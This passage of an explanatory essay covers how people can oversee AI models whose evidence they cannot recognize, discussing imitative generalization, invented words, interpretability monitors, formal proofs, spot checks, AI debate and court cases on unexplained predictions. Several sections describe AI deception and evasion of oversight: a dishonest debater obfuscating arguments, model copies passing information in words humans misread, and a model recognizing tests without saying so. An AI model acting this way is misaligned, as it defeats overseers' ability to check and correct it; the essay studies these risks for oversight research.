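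Barnes illustrates this with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labeled photographs happens to be standing on snow, but some of the huskies in the new photographs are on grass. An ordinary neural network might learn that a husky is any picture with a lot of white in the bottom half, because this fits the labels perfectly. Here is how the scheme might score that rule and a better one, with invented numbers:

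| Instructions | Log prior | Log likelihood of the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a big, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf | −10 | −50 | −60 |
| A husky is a picture with a lot of white in the bottom half | −25 | −50 | −75 |

Both rules fit the labeled photographs equally well, so the choice between them depends on prior knowledge. People know that a breed's name refers to the dog, not the ground under it, so they choose the first rule and will recognize a husky on grass.

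### When the strange instructions are true

The prior helps in the husky example because the strange rule there is false, but when a model relies on evidence people don't recognize, the strange rule may be true. Cardiologists, for example, would once have thought it very unlikely that any instructions for finding a narrowed valve on an ECG would work.

Suppose S is a set of instructions that is strange but true, and F is a familiar set that predicts the labels less well. Let Δ be the gap between their log priors, and let g be the amount by which S improves the log likelihood of an average example. After n examples, S has gained ng, so it overtakes F only when

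ng > Δ, or n > Δ/g

If Δ is 20, people consider F about 485 million times as plausible as S. If g is 0.01, S gives the correct label about 1% more probability than F does, such as 50.5% instead of 50%. S then needs 20/0.01 = 2,000 examples to become as plausible as F.

This is a minor obstacle for a common disease. EchoNext's developers had almost 800,000 pairs of tracings and scans for training. In the earlier screening example, where a model flagged 255 of 1,000 patients, knowing who was flagged improves the log likelihood by about 0.06 per patient, compared with giving everyone the average risk of 10%. At that rate, closing a gap of 20 would take about 330 patients. But if a pattern improved predictions by that much for only one patient in 1,000, it would take about 330,000. If the outcome also took ten years to appear, as with some strokes, researchers might never collect enough data.

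The search also keeps only the instructions with the highest total. After 1,900 examples, S would trail F by a single unit, and the scheme would discard S even though someone choosing between the two should give it a 27% chance of being right. *Notes on Learning the Prior* says that Christiano wanted to keep a range of hypotheses, each with its own probability, but that it is hard to see how any concrete version described so far would do this.

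More examples can also make things worse by favoring strange rules that are false. Suppose people using the wolf description miss a few odd-looking huskies in the labeled photographs, while the white-pixel rule catches every one. If the white-pixel rule gains 0.01 units per photograph, it makes up its 15-unit disadvantage after 1,500 photographs, and people end up with the wrong instructions. A shortcut and a real discovery can have the same low prior and fit the examples equally well, so people would still need to test the instructions at other hospitals and on other machines.

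### Knowledge that may not fit into words

The calculation assumes that people can follow the strange instructions. If a cardiologist cannot see the pattern that the instructions describe, they don't help her predict the labels, so g is zero and no number of examples is enough.

Barnes doubts that text can convey some kinds of knowledge efficiently. Writing down everything a network has learned about images would take an extremely long text, and it is even less clear how to write instructions that would help a person understand how proteins fold. A possible solution is to include a neural network in z, with notes on what its parts detect. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label photographs of dogs. Written instructions would have to take her through each image pixel by pixel, but the task becomes manageable if she is told when parts of a network detect floppy ears or a fluffy coat.

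When an ECG contains a pattern too fine for a cardiologist to see, she is in the same position as the blind person. A network could detect the pattern for her, but somebody would still have to write a note describing what each part of the network detects. "This part detects floppy ears" is useful to a person who knows what ears are. There might be no familiar term for the ECG pattern, in which case she couldn't learn from the note what the pattern is.

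The notes could also be wrong. Barnes points out that labeling a snow detector as a husky detector would fit the training photographs just as well. People could catch this mistake if they saw that ears, tail and fur had no effect on the supposed husky detector, because they expect those features to matter. They have no such expectations about a pattern that nobody has named.

Even the people who developed the idea have doubts about it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Barnes as saying that they had no version in mind that seemed likely to work. Christiano at first imagined z as something like a library of books, but later came to think it would have to reflect the structure of the neural network itself, which would mean people still had to interpret a network.

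In a related proposal, microscope AI, researchers would train a model, study what it had learned, and have people use that knowledge without ever using the model directly. Barnes reports that a team at OpenAI learned a lot about dog breeds from a tool that shows what the parts of an image network respond to. Delavari and colleagues did something similar with eyes. The doctors in their study scored 66%, which gives some idea of how much accuracy people might lose by not using the model directly.

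### Inventing a word for it

When a language has no word for what a model has detected, people could invent one. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new words to Gemma 3, a small language model from Google. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers adjusted only the new word's numbers until using the word in a request produced the kind of answer they wanted, such as a single sentence. Then they asked the model what the word meant.

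The model might have made up its reply, so the researchers put the model's description into the request in place of the new word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. They did this for seven concepts, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the intended ones. The model's longer descriptions closed 83%, and its best one-word synonyms closed 39%. Some descriptions left out a lot. The description of a new word that made the model use "like" more often closed only 32% of the gap.

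The model suggested "lack" as one synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it makes these models write briefly, although no person would take it to mean "brief".

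A description can therefore pass the researchers' test and still mean nothing to people. Hewitt and colleagues could tell that "lack" was odd only because they already knew that the new word stood for short answers. Suppose a model described a pattern in an ECG as "late softness". A cardiologist wouldn't know whether this was a good description, another "lack" or an invention. She could find out whether it was useful to people as Delavari and colleagues did, by teaching it to other doctors and seeing whether they got better at identifying the patients who were ill.

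### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it reports what produced the model's output. When a model uses evidence people don't recognize, a plausible explanation can be very unfaithful. In the screening example, a doctor could see a sign of disease in 43 of the 255 flagged patients. Suppose she could see no sign in the 745 patients the model cleared. The explanation that the model flags people with a visible sign of disease would then match its output for 788 of the 1,000 patients, and any cardiologist would find it sensible. But it wouldn't account for the other 212 flags, which include 50 of the 75 ill patients the model found. A faithful explanation of those flags would probably sound odd, and a doctor who preferred the more sensible explanation would choose the wrong one.

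Explanations of medical AI are often post hoc, meaning that separate software generates them afterward by approximating the model. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, set out the case against them before defending them. Cynthia Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. Boris Babic and colleagues call post hoc explanations "fool's gold" that satisfies people's wish to understand without helping them understand. In one study, explanation software produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. In another, people reported trusting a system about as much when its explanations contained no information as when they were genuine.

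Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They cite a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists used an AI system to look for lung lesions. Those who also saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate, because they were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues add that human experts often give reasons that differ from the process that led to their judgment, and people rely on them anyway.

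The heat maps probably helped because radiologists know what a lesion looks like and only needed to be shown where to look. They would help less with an ECG that looks normal to a cardiologist. The comparison with human experts is a better argument. Chemists could judge Kekulé's benzene ring without relying on his daydream. Similarly, an unfaithful explanation can justify a conclusion if the reason it gives is good.

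If a person supports a model's conclusion with a reason people recognize, the conclusion is only as reliable as that reason. An eye doctor who points to a dark ring around the optic disc and a dense network of vessels has real evidence that the eye is a man's. But people who use those signs are right about 66% of the time, and she can't claim the model's accuracy because it may have used other evidence.

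### Turning a model's activity into text

Researchers have made more progress with language models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy receives a sample of the original model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, and describes it in English. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions.

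This training does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful, but they became more informative as it went on. Anthropic used the method to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognized that it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers confirmed this by other methods. The check was worthwhile because two copies of one model could in principle pass information to each other in words like "lack", which a human reader would misunderstand. It was possible because people already understand the idea of a test. If the description had referred to an unfamiliar pattern in an ECG, the researchers might not have known what to look for.

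Another tool, the J-lens, picks out concepts that a language model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. One improvement filters out spurious words. A filter that kept only words that made sense to people would also remove "lack".

By December 2026, Anthropic was using tools that produce text to monitor its models, but did not consider them reliable enough to be its main defense. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully explaining how models work, a long-term goal that had proved difficult, to research likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning,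 so an overseer who only reads what a model writes may miss more of what it is doing. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Others think researchers may be able to explain most of a network. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks seemed hopelessly tangled mainly because of flawed early designs and weak tools for studying them. People could interpret almost none of the neurons (the small units that make up a network) in the last layer of one early image network. With ordinary design improvements, they could easily interpret 99% to 100% of them.

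If this holds for other networks, overseers may be able to read much of a model directly. But a network trained on everyday photographs mostly learns to detect things people have names for, such as cats and cars. A neuron in EchoNext might respond to a single pattern just as consistently, but a cardiologist would still have to work out how that pattern relates to a heart valve.

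## Can a claim be verified without understanding how it was reached?

An overseer may be able to check a model's conclusion directly even when nobody can interpret the evidence behind it. Suppose the conclusion is that 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 × 97. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying the two factors, regardless of whether the model found them by a clever method, a lucky guess or a process that no human could follow.

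### A proof that no human has read

Mathematicians can check much longer arguments in this way if they write them in a formal language such as Lean. Each step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones by accepted rules, and in Lean the rules are explicit enough for a program to check every step. The program rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule, and this check doesn't require understanding the idea behind the proof.

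In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. By November 21, more than 175,000 modules of the proof had passed formal checks, according to Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean and that six checkers have accepted it. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about sixteen and a half years.

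People who accept the theorem on this basis still have to trust the checkers. A bug could let a false step through, but each checker is a fairly small program that people have already used on many other proofs. All six checkers would have to miss a false step for it to survive.

They also have to trust the formal statement, because a checker can confirm only that the proof establishes the statement written in the file. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, and Novaknown reports that in about 38 of 290 machine-checked files, the formal statement was not the theorem claimed in the paper. A person has to catch this kind of mistake by reading the statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

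*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) shows how to do this. The audit concerns another of Claude's proofs, about Hilbert spaces, which have both lengths and angles. Mathematicians had already settled the same question for some Banach spaces, which need only lengths, so a proof file about those spaces could have passed every checker without proving anything new. The auditors expanded each definition in the statement and confirmed that the statement was about Hilbert spaces. They also listed the proof's assumptions, found only Lean's three standard axioms, and ran three checkers written in different programming languages.

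Philosophers argued about computer proofs long before AI could write them. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any flat map without giving neighboring countries the same color. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer check them. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it is right. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this one. He concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem was relying partly on a computer experiment and had changed what "proof" means.

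Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians. Their greatest genius, Simon, proves many theorems in the usual way, then stops giving proofs and only reports that he has verified a result. His colleagues come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that an argument nobody can survey may still be a proof. Teller saw surveying as how people find out that a proof is correct, so there could be other ways to find out.

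Tymoczko was right that belief in such a theorem depends partly on facts about machines. But Simon is more like EchoNext than like Claude with a Lean file. Simon's colleagues have only his record on other theorems, just as a cardiologist has only EchoNext's record on other patients. Claude had to write out every step of this proof, and the checkers would have rejected a wrong step regardless of Claude's record. Mathematicians still don't understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true, and they will want to if they hope to use the idea elsewhere, but they can know that it is true without that understanding.

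### Spot checks with a known chance of finding an error

Most claims don't come with a formal proof, and the person reviewing them may have only an hour. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when such a person can safely accept a language model's claim. They use the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. In their setup, the prover is the model and the verifier is a person who never looks inside the model.

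Their main example is a conference schedule. A model claims that its schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer draws one requirement at random, for example, that Lee's two sessions must not overlap. The model points to the relevant entries, and she compares them with the records. If Lee gives a talk from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, she rejects the schedule. If the check passes, she has a little more reason to accept it.

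To decide when she has run enough checks, she keeps a score that starts at 1. Suppose a false claim would pass each check with probability at most q. She divides the score by q each time a check passes, and rejects the claim if one fails. She accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of accepting a false claim she will tolerate. For a 5% risk, she waits for a score of 20. If she runs out of time first, she rejects the claim.

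This rule works because a false claim cannot expect its score to grow. If the score is now M, its average value after the next check is at most

q × (M/q) + (1 − q) × 0 = M

Zhang and colleagues prove that a false claim has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20, whatever answers the model gives, even if it adapts them to earlier questions. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair or unfavorable games has the same maximum chance of ever reaching $20.

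To account for her own mistakes, she can replace q with 1 − c(1 − q), where c is a lower bound on the probability that she carries out a check correctly. If she is right 90% of the time, q = 0.5 becomes 0.55. An eloquent answer to a general question adds nothing to the calculation, because nobody knows how often a false claim would come with one.

### Twenty requirements and a million numbers

Random checks can be a poor bargain. Suppose the schedule has 20 requirements and breaks one of them. A random draw finds the problem 1 time in 20, so q is 0.95, and the organizer needs n checks such that

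0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest such n is 59, almost three times the work of checking all 20 requirements once. This is partly because the draws repeat, but even without repeats she would have to check 19 of the 20 to bring the risk down to 5%.

Multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, is a much better case. Suppose a model gives C as the product of matrices A and B. In 1977, Rusins Freivalds showed how to test this without multiplying A by B. The reviewer picks a random column t of zeros and ones, computes Bt, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with Ct. If C is the correct product, the two always match.

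Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the model has put 51 in place of 50. There are four possible columns:

| t | A(Bt) | Ct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fails |

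If C is not the product AB, at least half of the vectors t made of 0s and 1s expose the error by making ABt differ from Ct. Let D = AB − C, and suppose the entry of D in row j and column k is not zero. If every number in t except the kth stays fixed, changing the kth from 0 to 1 changes the jth entry of Dt by a nonzero amount. That entry can be zero for at most one of the two choices, so at least one of them exposes the error.

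With q = 1/2, each pass doubles the score, so five passes raise it from 1 to 32. The reviewer can then accept, with at most a 1 in 32 chance of accepting a wrong product. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, five checks take about 15 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the ordinary method. If she instead checked entries of C at random and only one of the million was wrong, she would need about 3 million checks to reduce the risk of missing it to 5%.

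So checking takes less work because of how the test is designed. A wrong number anywhere in C shows up in at least half of all possible tests, while a broken requirement in the schedule shows up only when someone draws that requirement to check.

Adding checks to a review makes it more likely that the reviewer will reject a correct answer, because each check is another chance to make a mistake. In an example with 20-by-20 matrices, Zhang and colleagues suppose that the reviewer wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong product and at least a 90% chance of accepting a right one. With the error rates they assume, five is the only number of checks guaranteed to meet both targets. They have not tested the method on people, so nobody yet knows how reliable real reviewers would be.

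Questioning a model without such tests can be unreliable. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers to 513 very hard exam questions and was free to challenge anything. Haiku accepted 134 of the 417 wrong answers as they stood (32%) but only 24 of the 96 right ones (25%). The difference may be due to chance, but Haiku's approval did not indicate that an answer was right.

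### Debate before a human judge

A reviewer may not know which questions to ask about an AI's answer. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using a second model to find the answer's weak points. In their method, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which answer is right. Developers would reward the winner during training, hoping that honesty becomes the best way to win.

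*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One model writes a long piece of code, and its opponent claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first model defends the function by tracing through it. The opponent then picks out one step that relies on a library and claims that the version in use doesn't behave as documented. The judge now only needs to look up which version is in use and doesn't need to understand the rest of the code.

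This depends on the honest debater being able to find the flaw. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can prevent that with an obfuscated argument, which splits a claim into parts so that nobody can tell which part is false. Suppose x is the product of two 1,000-digit primes, and a dishonest model called Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers below x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Her opponent, Bob, can run a quick test which shows that x is not prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. But to say which one, he would have to find a factor, and no known method could do that in a reasonable time. If he picks a range at random, she divides it into ten smaller ones and he faces the same choice again.

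### Rewarding Alice only for finding errors

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2025, Bob gives each claim a probability instead of having to point to the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches a question small enough for a person to judge. At each stage, Alice earns points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and more if the error is large.

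In the prime number example, suppose that just one of the ten ranges contains a factor. Bob can say so and give each range a 10% chance of containing it, which is consistent with his view that x is not prime. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range without one. Bob's estimate for that range is off by only ten percentage points, so Alice earns little and her obfuscation no longer works.

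Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her average reward to little more than a fixed multiple of the share of questions she answers correctly, so an Alice who always answers wrongly earns almost nothing. This Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice. An honest Alice can beat any Bob if she knows the answers to all the smaller claims and her argument is stable. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability.

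An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. Honest but unstable arguments can lose because the protocol cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't need stability, but without it the method may reject many true claims.

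Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, explain the condition with a claim that is true if most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, so that a majority is 50. If Alice says that 66 support the claim when in fact most do not, she must be lying about at least 17. If she says that 50 do, she may be lying about only one. Bob can check papers at random from those she counts as support:

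| Papers Alice counts as support | False ones, at least | Chance that one check finds a lie | Random checks for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 26% | 11 |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 2% | 149 |

The second row repeats the conference schedule example, since Bob would do better to check all 50 papers. In the new protocol by Li and colleagues, Bob may object that the argument is too sensitive, and if he is right, Alice loses. The protocol's guarantee also holds for each question separately rather than on average. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats the human judge only as a source of yes-or-no answers.

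### What happens with real judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgments about little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. In the main debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another condition, known as consultancy, a single model argued for an answer that might be false, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

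Only the eight points of improvement above 50% clearly suggest that the debates led people toward the truth. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, and the group's initial accuracy was below the 50% that guessing would give. A debate that merely confused everyone would therefore have raised accuracy to about 50%. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when the researchers combined several people's answers and gave confident ones more weight.

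Debate did not consistently help AI judges. With no beliefs planted in advance, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why results vary so much. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, judges did 7 to 16 points better than under consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. They improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

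Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might supply an input on which the program fails, and the judge can work through it. Where debate did not help, judges tended to summarize the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of checking it. This is more a hypothesis than a finding because there were only five pairings, but it fits earlier results. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) note in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that debate had improved accuracy when debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text they could quote, but not reliably otherwise.

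Suppose two models debate whether a heart tracing shows a narrowed valve. Both may read tracings better than the cardiologist judging the debate, but she can't check their claims about a pattern she can't see. She has to take their word for it, like the judges whom debate did not help.

### Facts that don't break down into steps

Formal proof, random checks and debate all reduce a claim to something small that a checker or a person can assess. This is possible when the claim is hard to check mainly because there is so much to work through. A person could check any one line of the Riemann proof, and the only obstacle to checking the whole proof is its length of 17.4 million lines.

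Research on debate has mostly assumed that AI systems have far more computing power than their judges. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) doubt that this is usually why an AI system knows more than people do. They point out that, by a widely held principle of computer science, no physical machine, however intelligent, is likely to solve the hardest versions of certain problems efficiently. When a system such as AlphaFold seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. They conclude that an AI system's advantage may lie more in learned facts than in computation.

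A learned fact may have no steps to show a judge. Suppose Alice defends EchoNext's flag on a patient by splitting it into two claims: his tracing contains a certain pattern, and people with that pattern often have a narrowed valve. The cardiologist acting as judge can't assess the first claim because she can't see the pattern. Her knowledge of hearts doesn't help her assess the second, which Alice learned from hundreds of thousands of tracings paired with scans. Alice could divide the second claim into smaller ones, each about one of those patients, but a single patient with the pattern and a healthy valve would not refute the general claim. Imitative generalization tries to give the judge the missing facts as instructions, but she may be unable to apply them.

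The judge's own mistakes make this worse. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who never see the correct answers and must learn the truth from a judge's verdicts. Let d be the number of mistakes that even the best pair of cooperating debaters might make if the judge were always right. For some problems, if the judge gives k wrong verdicts, any debaters can make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k.

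Wrong verdicts can harm debaters more than wrong labels harm a model that learns from labeled examples. If 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong, the model's error rate can eventually come close to 5%. If a judge gives 500 wrong verdicts in 10,000 debates, the debaters' error rate can stay above 5%, by a factor that grows with d. A label gives the model the answer, but debaters learn from a verdict only which side won, and they may draw the wrong lesson about what makes an argument good.

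Lechner and colleagues constructed these worst cases for a proof, and ordinary debates may go better. But a judge who doesn't recognize the evidence is likely to keep repeating the same mistake. A cardiologist who was taught that an ECG cannot reveal a narrowed valve would reject every honest argument that it does, so k would rise with every such debate. Models trained to win her approval could learn to stop mentioning the valve.

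Lechner and colleagues also question whether debaters should be opponents. In one problem they constructed, opposed debaters with a sensible objective can keep giving the wrong answer half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

### Debating the tests instead

A defender of debate could reply that the models could argue about the data and the tests, which a judge can assess, instead of the tracing. Alice might claim that 75 of 255 flagged patients turned out to be ill, and the judge can look up any of those patients' scans.

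This reply is stronger than it may seem, because a claim about a proportion is very stable. Suppose only 26 patients are really ill, about the 10% expected without the model. Alice must then have lied about 49 of her 75, so a scan the judge picks at random from the 75 has a 65% chance of exposing her. The chance that three such scans all fail to expose her is about 4%. The judge would also have to check that Alice had not left flagged patients off the list, which she can do using the hospital's records.

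The judge can test Bob's claim even if it relies on a pattern she cannot see. In the earlier example, a model responded to two patterns that a doctor could not tell apart, and 57% of the patients with one were ill but only 10% of those with the other. If Bob can tell them apart, he could sort the next 255 flagged patients, before anyone scans them, into 105 with the first pattern and 150 with the second. If he sorted at random, about 44 of the 150 would be ill. If only 15 are, the judge has excellent evidence that Bob has found a difference that matters.

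He has to sort the patients before the scans. If he already knew the results, he could put 150 healthy people in one group and present them as proof that the flags were worthless.

By this point, though, the judge is relying on validation. She trusts Bob's sorting because it worked on other patients, just as she might have trusted EchoNext's flags. The debate has given her a better estimate for this patient, perhaps 57% or 10% instead of 29%, which could well change what she does. But the debate helps only where someone can find out which patients were ill, and only with differences that Bob can detect and has a reason to reveal. If the patient is unlike anyone in the records, Alice and Bob have no test results to argue about, and the judge cannot settle a dispute about the patient's tracing.

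## Do people affected by a decision need reasons they can recognize?

Suppose a teacher learns that nine of ten pupils copied their answers in a test, but not which nine. She can reasonably believe that Tom, one of the ten, probably copied. Most people would still think it unfair to fail him on that evidence, though they might let her fail him on the word of a witness who is right only 80% of the time.

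Whether an overseer may believe a conclusion is therefore separate from whether an institution may act on it. An institution can also be right to act on a conclusion it thinks is probably false. For example, a hospital can offer a scan to a flagged patient who is probably healthy. Whether the action is justified depends largely on how much it would burden him and whether he can refuse it.

### The Contraband Detector

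In *Plausible Cause*, Brennan-Marquez (2017) imagines a police tool called the Contraband Detector, which looks for homes that contain illegal weapons. It uses more than a hundred variables, and 80% of the homes it picks out do contain illegal weapons. It displays only an address, so the officers don't know which variables mattered. One day it displays "285 Court St., Apt. 2L", and the police ask a judge for a search warrant. The only fact they offer is the tool's track record.

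The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution allows a warrant only if there is "probable cause". On a literal reading, an 80% probability seems more than enough, but Brennan-Marquez thinks the judge should refuse the warrant. In his view, the police must be able to explain why the facts they know point to a crime, and the judge must be able to compare their explanation with the best innocent one.

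An explanation can fit the facts well and still be improbable. In one example, an 18-year-old called Evan has heart palpitations and unusually long limbs. Marfan syndrome would explain both, so Evan has good reason to call a doctor, but the disease affects only two or three people in 10,000 and he probably doesn't have it. A conclusion can also be probable when nobody can compare the explanations. Suppose 80% of homes that use ten times the normal amount of electricity have turned out to be drug factories. The occupant of one such home might be running computer servers instead, and a judge who has seen only the electricity bill can't tell which explanation is right. She at least understands what the police suspect and why, which she doesn't with the Contraband Detector.

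Brennan-Marquez finds support in *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979). Police had a warrant to search a tavern whose bartender they suspected of selling heroin. They also searched the customers, and found heroin on a man who had been playing pinball. The Supreme Court held that his presence in the tavern did not give them probable cause. Brennan-Marquez doubts that the result would have changed if a study had shown that 51% of the tavern's afternoon customers were involved with drugs. But the Court had no such study, and he accepts that the justices may have doubted that most of the customers were involved.

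Requiring reasons does not make the police accurate. When a federal judge examined New York's stop-and-frisk program, only 6% of stops had led to an arrest, although officers had given reasons for many of them, such as "furtive movements". People in a heavily policed neighborhood might well prefer the Contraband Detector. Brennan-Marquez grants this, and even expects that requiring explanations could make policing less accurate as machines improve, but he defends the requirement because it protects things other than accuracy.

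### What a judge could do with an explanation

Constitutional rights limit what a judge may consider. A tool that advises a judge might rely on people's religion or politics, or on a stand-in for race such as a zip code, and this would be troubling even if it made the tool more accurate. In *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992), prosecutors told a sentencing jury that the defendant belonged to the Aryan Brotherhood, a racist prison gang. His membership may well have been evidence of bad character, but the Supreme Court held that prosecutors should not have used it, because they had shown only what he believed. A judge who doesn't know what a tool relied on can't apply a limit like this.

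Reasons that people recognize also give them a chance to answer. Brennan-Marquez describes a woman called Lyra, whose apartment the police search for an illegal gambling parlor. They find nothing, and she asks why they came. In one version, a supervisor tells her that the police suspected a gambling ring in the building and that neighbors had seen a stream of visitors at her door. Lyra can reply that she was on vacation and her brother was throwing parties. In the other version, the supervisor says that her apartment was flagged by a tool that is right 80% of the time, which gives her nothing to answer. Nobody represents Lyra when the police apply for the warrant, so the judge has to think of the innocent explanation for her, and can do so only by knowing what the police think they have found.

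Brennan-Marquez also worries about police discretion. If the tool flagged 1,000 homes, the police would probably choose which ones to search, knowing that a judge would approve every warrant. The public would not know what kind of crime the police were pursuing. Some illegal weapons belong to street criminals and others to people who refuse on principle to register their guns, and the 80% figure doesn't show which group the tool finds. The public might also miss a discovery it would want to know about. For example, the tool might be relying on a link between heavy coffee drinking and fraud that exists because caffeine weakens self-control.

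Some of these concerns can be addressed without explaining each flag. Police who had an excellent explanation for each of 1,000 homes could choose among them just as freely, and drawing lots would restrain them better. Information about the cases the tool learned from would show which kind of gun owner it finds. Lyra's complaint is harder to address, because nobody could spot the mistake in her case without an explanation of that case. If the police searched all 1,000 homes, they would find no weapon in 200, and none of those households could have pointed out what the tool got wrong.

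### Looking inside the detector

In *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, Selbst (2017) replies that the Contraband Detector is more mysterious than any real machine. A court can ask the people who build a real model where they got their data and what they assumed. Testers can change one input at a time and see how the output changes. Selbst also objects to the electricity example. A model with information that distinguished drug factories from homes full of computer servers would give the two different probabilities, and so would in effect have considered the innocent explanation.

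The scholars Brennan-Marquez and Selbst disagree about how the Supreme Court reasoned in *United States v. Sokolow* (1989). Federal agents had stopped a man at Honolulu airport. He had bought $2,100 worth of tickets with $20 bills, made a 20-hour round trip to spend 48 hours in Miami, and checked no luggage. He seemed nervous, and his name didn't match the one listed for his phone number. The Court held that these facts were suspicious together, though each could be innocent by itself. Brennan-Marquez thinks the justices were looking for the story that best explained the facts, and that an innocent story might have explained them better if Miami had been hosting the Super Bowl that weekend. Selbst thinks they were adding up signs of drug dealing, much as a model would, without asking why those signs are associated with it, so the Super Bowl would have been one more fact to add.

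Selbst argues that a demand for "an explanation" is too vague, and that courts should ask for whatever would settle a particular concern. If the concern is racial discrimination, testers can vary race in the data, account for other variables connected with it, and see whether the output changes. If the concern is reliability, the court can ask for evidence of it, as the Supreme Court did in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). An anonymous caller had told the police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. The Court held that the call alone did not justify frisking him. It wanted some sign that the caller was reliable, but not a full account of who the caller was and how he knew.

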